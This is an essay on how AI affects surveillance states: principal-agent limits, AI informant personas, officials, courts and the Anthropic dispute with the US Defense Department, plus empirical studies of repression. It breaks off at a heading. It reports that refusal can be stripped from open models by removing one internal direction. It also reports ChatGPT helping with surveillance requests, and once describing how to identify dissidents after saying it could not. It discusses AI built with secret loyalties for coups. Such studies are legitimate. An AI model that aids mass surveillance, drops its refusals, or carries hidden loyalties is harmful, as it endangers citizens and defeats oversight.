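A government that has bought cameras and downloaded a language model still needs people who will act on what the software finds. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, here the ruler, relies on an agent who has different goals and knows more about the work. An officer who doesn't want to question a family can report that nobody was home, and the ruler has no easy way to check.

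Suppose that an official gains *g* from quiet disobedience, in saved effort or a clear conscience. If the ruler discovers disobedience with probability *m* and the punishment costs the official *L*, fear keeps the official obedient only when

*m* × *L* > *g*

A ruler who detects one act of disobedience in 50 has to threaten a punishment more than 50 times as large as the gain from disobeying. If software detects half of them, a punishment a little over twice the gain is enough. AI can therefore loosen the cooperation constraint even where it doesn't replace anyone.

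Rulers who monitor people more closely still have to decide whom to trust with the monitoring. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that a secret police force is best at finding popular opposition when it is unified, so that officers share what they know, and when it recruits from all parts of society. But a unified force could also overthrow the ruler, so rulers who mainly fear a coup divide the work among rival agencies and recruit from a narrow group they trust. Greitens compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines and finds that such agencies gather worse intelligence and, because they cannot tell who is dangerous, use more violence.

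Language models could ease this dilemma. A ruler could recruit from one loyal region and still understand what people say in the others. One program could also combine reports that rival agencies refuse to share, as long as the agencies report honestly. But whoever ran that program would know more than any agency chief, and intelligence chiefs are already dangerous to rulers. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed Park Chung-hee, the dictator he served.

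### Informants

The Stasi had fewer than 4,000 informants inside groups it considered hostile. Police can now try using invented people instead of informants in groups that meet online. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported on Overwatch, a product that the New York company Massive Blue sells to American police. Its AI personas have photographs and life stories, and they exchange messages with suspects. The company's examples included a 14-year-old boy, meant to attract child traffickers, and a "radicalized" protester who was 36, divorced and lonely. Pinal County in Arizona signed a contract worth $360,000, but as of summer 2024 the personas had not led to any known arrests.

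An experiment on Reddit is better evidence of what personas can do. Researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments in a debating forum over several months, some under invented identities such as that of a rape survivor. The researchers reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. But the forum was open to anyone, and a private group usually wants somebody to vouch for a new member.

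Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of personas, based in different American cities, that post ordinary content for months and then gain admission to the Signal and Telegram groups where people organize protests. He is right that existing models could write the messages. A persona in a group would get around end-to-end encryption, because every member can read the group's messages.

AI personas would take far less labor to run than human informants. An officer in the Stasi's military department had about twenty informants to meet and check, while one officer could probably supervise several hundred personas. Personas also wouldn't confess to a pastor, as a human informant might.

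A group can protect itself by admitting only people whom a member has met in person, though this slows its growth. The state then needs a human informant again, because an AI persona cannot pick up what people say once they leave their phones in another room.

AI may make informants easier to find. Stasi officers had to investigate each candidate before approaching them. A model with access to private messages and bank records could draw up a list of people who are in debt or have quarreled with the rest of their group. A candidate still has to agree, though, and can tell a friend afterwards.

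### Analysts

People who listen to private conversations sometimes object to what they hear. In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 signed a public letter refusing to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. They complained, among other things, that the army used private information to pressure people into becoming informants. Software has since taken over some of the unit's listening and translation, so future analysts may never hear the calls that would have troubled them.

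Automation also reduces the number of people who can leak. If each person with access has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, a service with 5,000 analysts has a 99 percent chance of a leak that year, compared with 18 percent for a service with 200 engineers.

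However, each of the 200 engineers could copy far more than an analyst who sees only a few files. Edward Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, and he took documents from across the National Security Agency. A smaller staff will probably leak less often, but each leak could reveal much more. A smaller staff also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Most of what the public knows about Unit 8200's language software comes from Israeli intelligence sources who talked to journalists after the unit began using it.

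### Officials

A state exercises much of its power over citizens through civil servants, who issue permits, keep registers and approve dismissals. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls them a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they do or want. Nagawa argues that AI is making officials easier to monitor, because governments collect more data on their own staff and can now merge records once kept in separate systems. Leaders can then identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

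There are early signs of such monitoring. Prosecutors in Shanghai have to explain in writing why they want to be more lenient than their software recommends. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump appointees had told managers at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency that AI would search staff communications for hostility to President Trump or Elon Musk. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions.

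Nagawa's argument is strongest for leaking, which often leaves a trace in the records of who opened a file. Slow-walking is harder to detect because an official who delays an order out of conscience looks like one who is overworked. If one slow case in 100 is deliberate, software that flags every slow case as deliberate will be wrong 99 times in 100. Officials can also obstruct an order by following every rule exactly, which leaves no violation on record.

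A ruler might not mind also punishing tired people. But frightened officials exaggerate threats to look loyal, so the ruler would have more obedient staff but worse information.

### Police and soldiers

Police still make arrests and break up crowds, and they can refuse to do either. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, the KGB's elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Arendt and Amodei both warned that machines could remove this check.

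For now, machines are not good enough to replace police and soldiers. A drone can drop explosives or tear gas on a crowd, as Israeli drones did with tear gas at the Gaza border in 2018. Arrests are much harder to automate, because the machine would have to get into a flat, find the right person among frightened relatives and restrain them without killing them. A regime that replaced its police with the machines that are easiest to build would find it easier to kill people than to detain them. Even a government that didn't mind the deaths would lose the chance to question the people it killed.

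Surveillance can weaken the enforcers' power to refuse long before any robot replaces them. Suppose the imaginary East Germany knows the names of its 1,600 organizers. A hundred four-officer teams, each making three arrests a day, could detain them all in under a week. Each arrest puts little strain on an officer's conscience, and the government can choose its 400 most loyal officers. If the organizers instead bring 100,000 people onto the streets, the government needs thousands of officers willing to use force in public, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd.

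The need for people's cooperation therefore limits preventive repression least and mass violence most. Better information lets a regime rely more on preventive repression and less on mass violence, if it can solve the problem of false alarms.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A government that depends on AI also depends on the companies that supply it. In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused a request from the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) over domestic surveillance. The outcome is the best available test of how much such a refusal can achieve.

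American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

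The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the law already prohibits mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in such surveillance, which he called illegal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that some of it is legal, because the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for everyone.

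On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might spy or sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power". Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

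OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that same day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the two sides added stricter language on surveillance a few days later.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as amended March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses included foreign intelligence analysis and some collection | "All lawful purposes" |
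| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | No general exclusion | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own filters on a cloud service, and its cleared staff |

The last row matters most for a state that wants to break its promise. The California court found that Anthropic could neither enforce its ban by technical means nor see how the department used Claude. It would have learned of a violation only if someone inside the government had told it. OpenAI says its filters let it verify that the department respects the limits. But a request to summarize travel records may not give a filter any information about why the officer wants the summary or where the records came from.

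Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing its views on AI, but said the department could choose any vendor it liked. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work. The California court had found no basis for this fear, because Anthropic cannot access Claude once the government has installed it.

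The case was still open in November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (July 2026), a defense bill then in Congress would forbid the government to designate an American company for declining contract terms.

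The Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products and was working more with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The change took longer than planned because Claude was part of so many systems, including the Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyzes intelligence. Google had let its contract for Project Maven, the program behind that system, expire in 2019 after its employees protested, and the program had continued with other suppliers.

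Anthropic's refusal disrupted the government's work for about eight months but did not deny it the technology. The refusal had some effect on the terms, since OpenAI's amended ban on using purchased data covers the practice Amodei had objected to. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If enough of them refused to do such work, the government would find it harder to replace one supplier with another.

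All this happened in a country where a company can sue the government and sometimes win. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and assist the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese AI company that objected would have no comparable court to turn to. A foreign supplier can still withdraw, as Microsoft did when it cut off some of Unit 8200's services, which is one reason for a surveillance state to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

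### Refusals by the model

Developers also train their models to decline some requests. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent tested how well this works for surveillance. They put 55 direct, plain-language requests to the version of ChatGPT available without logging in, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the requests, or 60 percent.

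ChatGPT helped with six of seven requests about infrastructure, including one for hiding microphones in an apartment. It also wrote a program that silently records a Telegram group and ranks the ten most influential accounts. It helped with only two of seven requests for systems that would monitor people automatically with little human review. When asked for a tool to suppress protests, it said it could not help identify dissidents, but then described how such a system would identify them.

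Hussain and Vincent did not try to choose a representative set of requests, so the 60 percent figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. They also asked for only a paragraph or a piece of code each time, which falls well short of a working system. Some requests were for things that are legal in many places, such as a network of license plate cameras. The results do show that neither a state nor its citizens can count on ChatGPT to refuse.

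Training a model to refuse the daily work of surveillance is even harder. Secret police can ask for a summary of a phone call without mentioning dissidents, and a company's customer service department makes the same request thousands of times a day. To tell them apart, the model would need information about who is asking and what will happen to the people on the call, which the police can leave out.

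A state can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The model runs on the state's own computers, so the developer can neither see how the police use it nor withdraw it. The police can also remove its refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues gave 13 open models harmful and harmless requests and recorded the numbers inside each model as it processed them. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a single direction. When the researchers edited a model so that it could no longer represent this direction, it largely stopped refusing, and its other abilities hardly changed.

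Developers may find ways to make refusals harder to remove, but older models remain available, and sorting phone calls does not require the newest ones. Refusals by models and their suppliers therefore limit governments that want the best hosted systems more than governments that will settle for running an adequate system themselves.

### Courts

Judges can refuse to authorize surveillance, and American courts have begun to treat comprehensive location tracking differently from following one suspect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a program in Baltimore in which aircraft photographed most of the city throughout the day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but police could follow the dot home and combine its movements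 with other records.

Other cases concern geofence warrants, which order a company to identify every phone that was near a certain place at a certain time. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), another appeals court held that the Constitution forbids them, partly because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer one. Other courts have been more permissive, and the question reached the Supreme Court in 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Google had already acted on its own, announcing in December 2023 that it would store users' location history on their phones, where it could no longer search everyone's records for the police.

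These rulings limit what the government may demand, but not necessarily what it may buy. According to The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance*, a bill to close this loophole passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology drew the judges' attention to how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

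Courts also depend on others' cooperation. A judge learns of illegal surveillance only if a defendant, an official or a company brings it to court, and a ruling has effect only if the police obey it.

### The many hands

All these refusals fit an older argument that anyone who seizes or abuses power needs the help of many people, each of whom can refuse. A ruler cannot personally read the mail, guard the prisons or collect the taxes.

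Anthropic applies this argument to its own product in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic writes that illegitimate grabs for power have historically needed the help of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that replacing these people with AI might remove an important check. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks.

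An AI's refusal to cooperate would restore only part of the check that human officials provide. Officials can also leak information or join the opposition, while Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing. Anthropic says that Claude's judgment is not yet reliable enough and that mistakes could do serious harm. Claude's constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit it.

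In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have had to rely on other people, which spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. They distinguish open loyalty from secret loyalty. A head of state could openly order the military to use AI that obeys only him, or a developer could train a model to covertly serve the developer's interests, even after the army had installed it. A small group could also gain an advantage through exclusive access to the most capable models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to obey the law, let outside experts look for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

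History only partly supports this argument, because regimes have usually found enough people willing to take part. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and few of them fanatics. Before their first massacre, at Józefów in Poland in July 1942, their commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent did not take part, including those who found other ways to avoid shooting, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 Jews that day.

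If a regime can find people for that, it can find people to read letters. It can also divide surveillance into small tasks, so an analyst who writes a summary may never learn what happened to the person it describes.

The number of people who refuse orders understates how much the possibility of refusal restrains rulers, because rulers don't give orders that they expect their forces to disobey. Refusal matters most when it spreads. A commander can quickly replace one soldier who won't fire, but a whole unit that refuses to act can decide the outcome, as the passivity of many East German officers helped to do in 1989.

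Needing many people's cooperation is probably a stronger check on someone trying to seize power than on a regime that already has it. A would-be dictator in a democracy has to rely on soldiers and officials who joined under different rules. An established dictatorship has had decades to choose its staff. The Stasi, for example, recruited the children of its own officials. Replacing people with AI would therefore remove more protection from a democracy than it would have from East Germany.

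### A smaller staff

If a surveillance state needed only a few hundred engineers, the ruler could pay them well, house them together and have their families watched. The ruler could even assign a five-person team to each engineer, as China does for important targets, since watching 200 engineers this way would take 1,000 people.

The engineers would also be more dangerous to the ruler than the officers they replaced. A Stasi officer who changed sides could warn the people in his own files, but an engineer might be able to delete a whole movement from the watch list, or give a rival general access to the ruler's location. An engineer could also build a secret loyalty into the AI, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, and the ruler would need other engineers to look for it. Because their skills are rare, the ruler would have to keep some engineers even after he stopped trusting them.

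A cautious ruler might give the same recordings to two rival teams and compare their results. This would be the kind of fragmentation Greitens describes, but it would lose less intelligence because both teams could search all the material instead of each guarding its own half. It would not help if the teams agreed to deceive him, and a few dozen people can agree on this more easily than 91,000.

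## Measured effects of surveillance on protest and repression

Governments buy surveillance where they expect unrest, which makes its effects hard to measure. Suppose one city has ten protests a year and buys cameras that prevent four of them, while a quiet city has one protest and buys nothing. The city with cameras still has six times as many protests, so someone who simply compared the two would conclude that cameras cause unrest. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the surveillance.

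### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchases of face recognition software. They took the unrest data from GDELT, which software compiles from news reports, and the purchase data from a finance ministry archive of almost three million contracts. Police and other security agencies awarded 28,023 of these contracts to face recognition companies.

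When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the agencies were mostly reacting to it.

To find out whether the software then prevented unrest, the researchers used the weather. Rain can keep a crowd at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings people out. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, the local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favored unrest had less effect where the police already had more face recognition software. They estimated that

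Effect of favorable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

where *A* is the amount of software the police had bought by the previous quarter, in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average amount, the effect is 0.92. In one with a standard deviation more, it is 0.69, or a quarter less.

| One standard deviation more of | Effect of favorable weather on unrest |
|---|---|
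| Face recognition bought by the police | A quarter weaker |
| Face recognition and high-resolution cameras bought together | About half as strong |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No clear change |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear change |

Cameras alone made no measurable difference, which fits the argument that collecting data achieves little without interpreting it. The result for hospitals and schools makes it less likely that prefectures that readily adopt new technology simply had less unrest.

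The estimate is imprecise, however, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Prefectures that bought more software may also have had better-organized police, since the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. A contract doesn't show that anyone used the software. Only about a quarter of the events counted as unrest were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, for example to boycott something. The results were similar for all three types of event.

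### Police hiring and company growth

Beraja and colleagues also found that a year after buying face recognition software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Both changes were statistically significant, but not necessarily large. The researchers suggest that the software did some of the work of patrol officers but required more people to analyze its output.

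This is more direct evidence that technology replaces workers than China's procurement notices or vendors' claims. But it covers new recruits, not total staff, and leaves out grid workers and informants. A department that had just bought software may also have had less money for salaries. The finding is therefore compatible with the other signs that China's total surveillance workforce has not shrunk.

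The companies that sold the software benefited too. Beraja and colleagues looked at each company's first police contract from a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Within two years of that contract, the company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the extra products were for shops and other commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

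Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with contracts from hospitals, schools and similar buyers in places with as much unrest. The police contracts led to more new software, perhaps because they gave companies access to police data. If so, spending prompted by unrest helps produce better tools against later unrest. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

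### More arrests in China, fewer in East Germany

Surveillance could increase arrests by exposing more opponents, or reduce arrests by clearing people whom the police would otherwise arrest on suspicion. Studies of China and East Germany suggest opposite effects.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examined the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began operating in 2003. The system linked population databases with internet monitoring and identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, it notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

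The system reached some counties before others, so Xu could use a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = change in counties with the system − change in counties without it

This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as one having always had more dissidents. It works only if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished the first phase. Counties in those prefectures then spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than comparable counties did. Xu estimated the two figures with statistical methods that should err in opposite directions. Both figures exclude most of the cost of the system itself, which the central government paid. Automated alerts thus seem to have increased spending on the agencies that had to act on them.

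The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US congressional commission. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. The increase is proportionally large but amounts to only about 60 more prisoners a year across all the pilot counties.

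Xu argues that a ruler who can't identify serious opponents has to keep everyone fairly content with public services. Surveillance that identifies those opponents lets the ruler arrest a few people and spend less on the rest. In counties with the first-phase system, spending on welfare, education and agriculture grew more slowly, and the shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending. On these figures, surveillance saved local governments money even though they spent more on security.

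The ministry gave the 40 prefectures awards for their work on the system, so their police chiefs may have been unusually ambitious and would have spent more anyway. Spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The prisoner database includes only cases that human rights groups heard about. By 2017, the difference in prisoners between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

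Steinert (2023), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, compared East German counties between 1984 and 1988. He measured surveillance both as informants per inhabitant and as informants per person the Stasi was investigating as a possible opponent. By both measures, counties with more informants had fewer political prisoners the next year. Going from a low to a high density of informants reduced the expected number of political prisoners by about five.

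Steinert gives two reasons. A regime that wants total control will imprison people it is unsure about, so better information spares some harmless people. The Stasi could also use more *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), its term for secretly wrecking a person's life. Agents sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, spread rumors within opposition groups, and had employers demote people. They also broke into flats and removed objects to make residents doubt their own minds, and some victims of *Zersetzung* killed themselves.

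*Zersetzung* was more common in counties with more informants per inhabitant, but this result is weaker than the one on imprisonment. It disappeared in some of Steinert's checks, including one that used informants per suspect and filled in missing data. Counting only prisoners could therefore make a shift to quieter methods look like a fall in repression.

Steinert argues that his estimate is, if anything, too low, because the Stasi sent more informants to counties with more dissent, where one would expect more prisoners. But the estimate may also be too high, because many informants were party members and the Stasi may have found it easier to recruit in loyal counties, which would have had few political prisoners anyway. Informants may also have frightened people into silence. Steinert controls for the number of dissidents the Stasi had registered, but the Stasi may have known least about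 dissent where it had the fewest informants.

The Chinese and East German results can both be right. In Xu's account, China went from knowing little about individuals to knowing more, and could then arrest opponents it had previously missed. East Germany already knew a great deal, so further information may have mainly helped it separate dangerous people from harmless ones. The gap found in China had disappeared by 2017, which would fit a pattern in which arrests rise when a new system arrives and fall later, but one case is not enough to establish that pattern.

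Similarly, according to a study of Syria's civil war by Anita Gohdes, the government used more targeted violence where it could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate violence where it could not.

### Damage to trust

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2020) studied how the Stasi's informants had affected East German society after reunification. They compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of district borders. These counties could have different densities of informants despite being otherwise similar, because the Stasi's district offices had a good deal of freedom in how they recruited.

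People in areas that had had more informants later trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The comparison assumes that nothing else important, such as how well a district managed its economy, changed at the same borders.

Digital surveillance might damage social trust and regime legitimacy less than surveillance by people does. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, asked more than 500 students at two Chinese universities to read about a campus issue. Some read that the authorities were monitoring it digitally, others read that people were monitoring it, and a third group read nothing about surveillance. Reading about monitoring by people clearly reduced the students' trust in others and their view of the regime as legitimate. Reading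 about digital monitoring reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on perceived legitimacy.

Both kinds of monitoring made students less willing to speak out or protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join in. If this holds outside the experiment, a regime that replaced informants with software would keep most of the deterrence and provoke less resentment. But the students were responding to a text, and what they said they would do may differ from what they would do if a real protest took place.

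Xu also studied the explosions that killed 173 people at the port of Tianjin in August 2015, when online surveillance and censorship in China increased tenfold. A national survey was under way at the time. People interviewed just after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than people interviewed just before, but they trusted others as much. The disaster itself may have changed some of these opinions.

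The effects on behavior may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring leads people in China to regulate themselves and watch one another, so they follow everyday rules. They argue that people then get used to the monitoring, revise their estimate of the risk and comply less.

Digital surveillance might also lose this advantage if it imitated informants. An AI persona that spends months in a group chat pretending to be a friend betrays the group's members much as a human informant would, and people who heard of such cases might trust new acquaintances less.

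### Digital repression and how long regimes last

The claim that digitally repressive dictatorships last longer rests largely on statistics in Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), *Digital Repression in Autocracies*. They combined experts' ratings of six practices (monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and creating state-controlled alternatives to social media) into one index, then compared dictatorships between 2001 and 2017.

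In a typical year, a dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of at least one protest. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than the typical variation, that chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Cambodia shows why such a result is hard to interpret. After a disputed election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor opponents online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also put protests down by force, which may have done as much to reduce them.

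The results on survival depend on what is compared:

| Comparison | Effect of one more unit of digital repression |
|---|---|
| Between different regimes | The yearly risk of collapse is about 1.3 percentage points lower |
| Within the same regime over time | Close to zero and not statistically significant |

The average risk of collapse was 3.7 percent a year, so a reduction of 1.3 points is large. If the risk stayed constant from year to year, the reduction would raise a regime's expected lifespan from about 27 years to 42. But the result was no longer statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used two other standard methods. Part of the reduction may also reflect the wealth and stability of the regimes that build such systems.

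Comparing a regime with itself over time avoids most of this problem, since its history and geography stay the same. That comparison showed no benefit, but only 41 regimes collapsed during the period, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The index is also a poor measure of surveillance. Only one of its six parts concerns monitoring, and a government can score highly by cutting off the internet, which stops people from writing messages that it could otherwise read.

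Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killing tended to increase when digital repression did. They conclude that governments use digital tools to choose targets for violence, not to replace it. In Egypt, for example, the authorities reportedly installed spyware on dissidents' phones from 2016 and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. Frantz and colleagues' findings are closer to Xu's on China than to Steinert's on East Germany.

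Some penalties need little violence or labor. In 2004 the Venezuelan government compiled a list of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office, and distributed it to officials in an easily searchable program called Maisanta. Xu's article on the Golden Shield cites a study by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, which found that the earnings of the people on the list fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The voters had signed their own names, so identifying them required no interpretation, and thousands of officials could punish them as part of their ordinary work.

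### Russia and Iran

The evidence on face recognition in Russia and Iran consists mostly of individual cases. Moscow's police used the metro's cameras to make arrests, but those arrests do not show how many protests the cameras prevented, because Russia was also imposing long prison sentences for criticizing the war in Ukraine, and many of its critics had left the country. To isolate the cameras' effect, a researcher could compare people who had protested equally often but lived near stations that got face recognition at different times.

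Iran shows why averages should be read with caution. It ranked among the most digitally repressive dictatorships in Frantz and colleagues' index, yet it had protests every year from 2000 to 2017. It shut down the internet nationwide during large protests in November 2019. Its cameras did not prevent the crowds of January 2026, though they may have kept some people at home. We cannot judge how well the cameras worked from the size of the protests, because a government with fewer opponents would have had less reason to install them.

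### Why these studies cannot settle the effect of language models

Nearly all the data in these studies predate capable language models. Beraja and colleagues analyzed Chinese purchases only through 2019, and the Golden Shield, which Xu studied, relied on databases, keyword searches and cameras. Such systems could find a known person or a forbidden phrase, but could not interpret a family's private code, such as "garden party". If reading everyone's messages lets police find organizers earlier, language models could prevent more protests than face recognition did, though they could also overwhelm the police with false alarms.

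The East German studies are a better guide in one way, because Stasi informants understood what people said. Steinert's results suggest that a regime with that kind of information might imprison fewer people and secretly harass more. But informants could also carry out the harassment, and they covered far fewer conversations than software can, so the studies cannot show what happens when a state interprets nearly everything its citizens say.

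Future studies will also have trouble finding places to compare. Xu could compare counties that got the Golden Shield earlier with those that got it later, but many Chinese police bureaus announced within a short time in early 2025 that they were adopting DeepSeek's model. Differences in how the bureaus used it might still allow a comparison, if researchers could identify them. For comparisons between countries, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2025) extends another set of ratings to 2024. That covers the first two years after ChatGPT's release, which is probably too short a period to detect changes in something as rare as the fall of a regime.

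Better censorship could also distort the results. Beraja and colleagues counted unrest from news reports, and argued that China had generally not censored news of local unrest. If software now deletes videos of a protest within seconds, fewer journalists will hear of it, and reported unrest may fall even if actual unrest does not. Steinert avoided this problem by using the Stasi's own records of informants, suspects and prisoners, which became available only after the regime fell.

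## Whether cheap surveillance makes a dictatorship last longer

Surveillance can help a regime last longer only by preventing the events that would have ended it. Researchers have mostly studied its effect on protest, but dictators have lost power to regime insiders far more often than to popular uprisings.

### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He left out natural deaths, elections and orderly successions. He could establish what had happened in 303 of the cases.

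| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, even if no soldier took part. One example is Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964.

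A regime can outlive its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by the rules that determine who can lead and whose interests count. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from the same inner circle, and the regime continued. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics replaced his monarchy with a different dictatorship. The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years among the 280 that existed between 1946 and 2010. Regimes survived the fall of a leader about half the time.

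Geddes and colleagues distinguish regimes that fell to coercion (a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion) from those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Coercion ended more than 80 percent of regimes built around one person and more than 60 percent of those run by a dominant party. Military regimes more often ended without coercion.

Coups have become less common. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, report that military coups accounted for almost half of dictators' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 percent in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. These percentages are not directly comparable with Svolik's, because they include exits through elections and deaths in office and count only military coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that coups declined because there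 were fewer military regimes and Western governments began to suspend aid after coups, and that social media made it easier for crowds to gather.

### What surveillance can prevent

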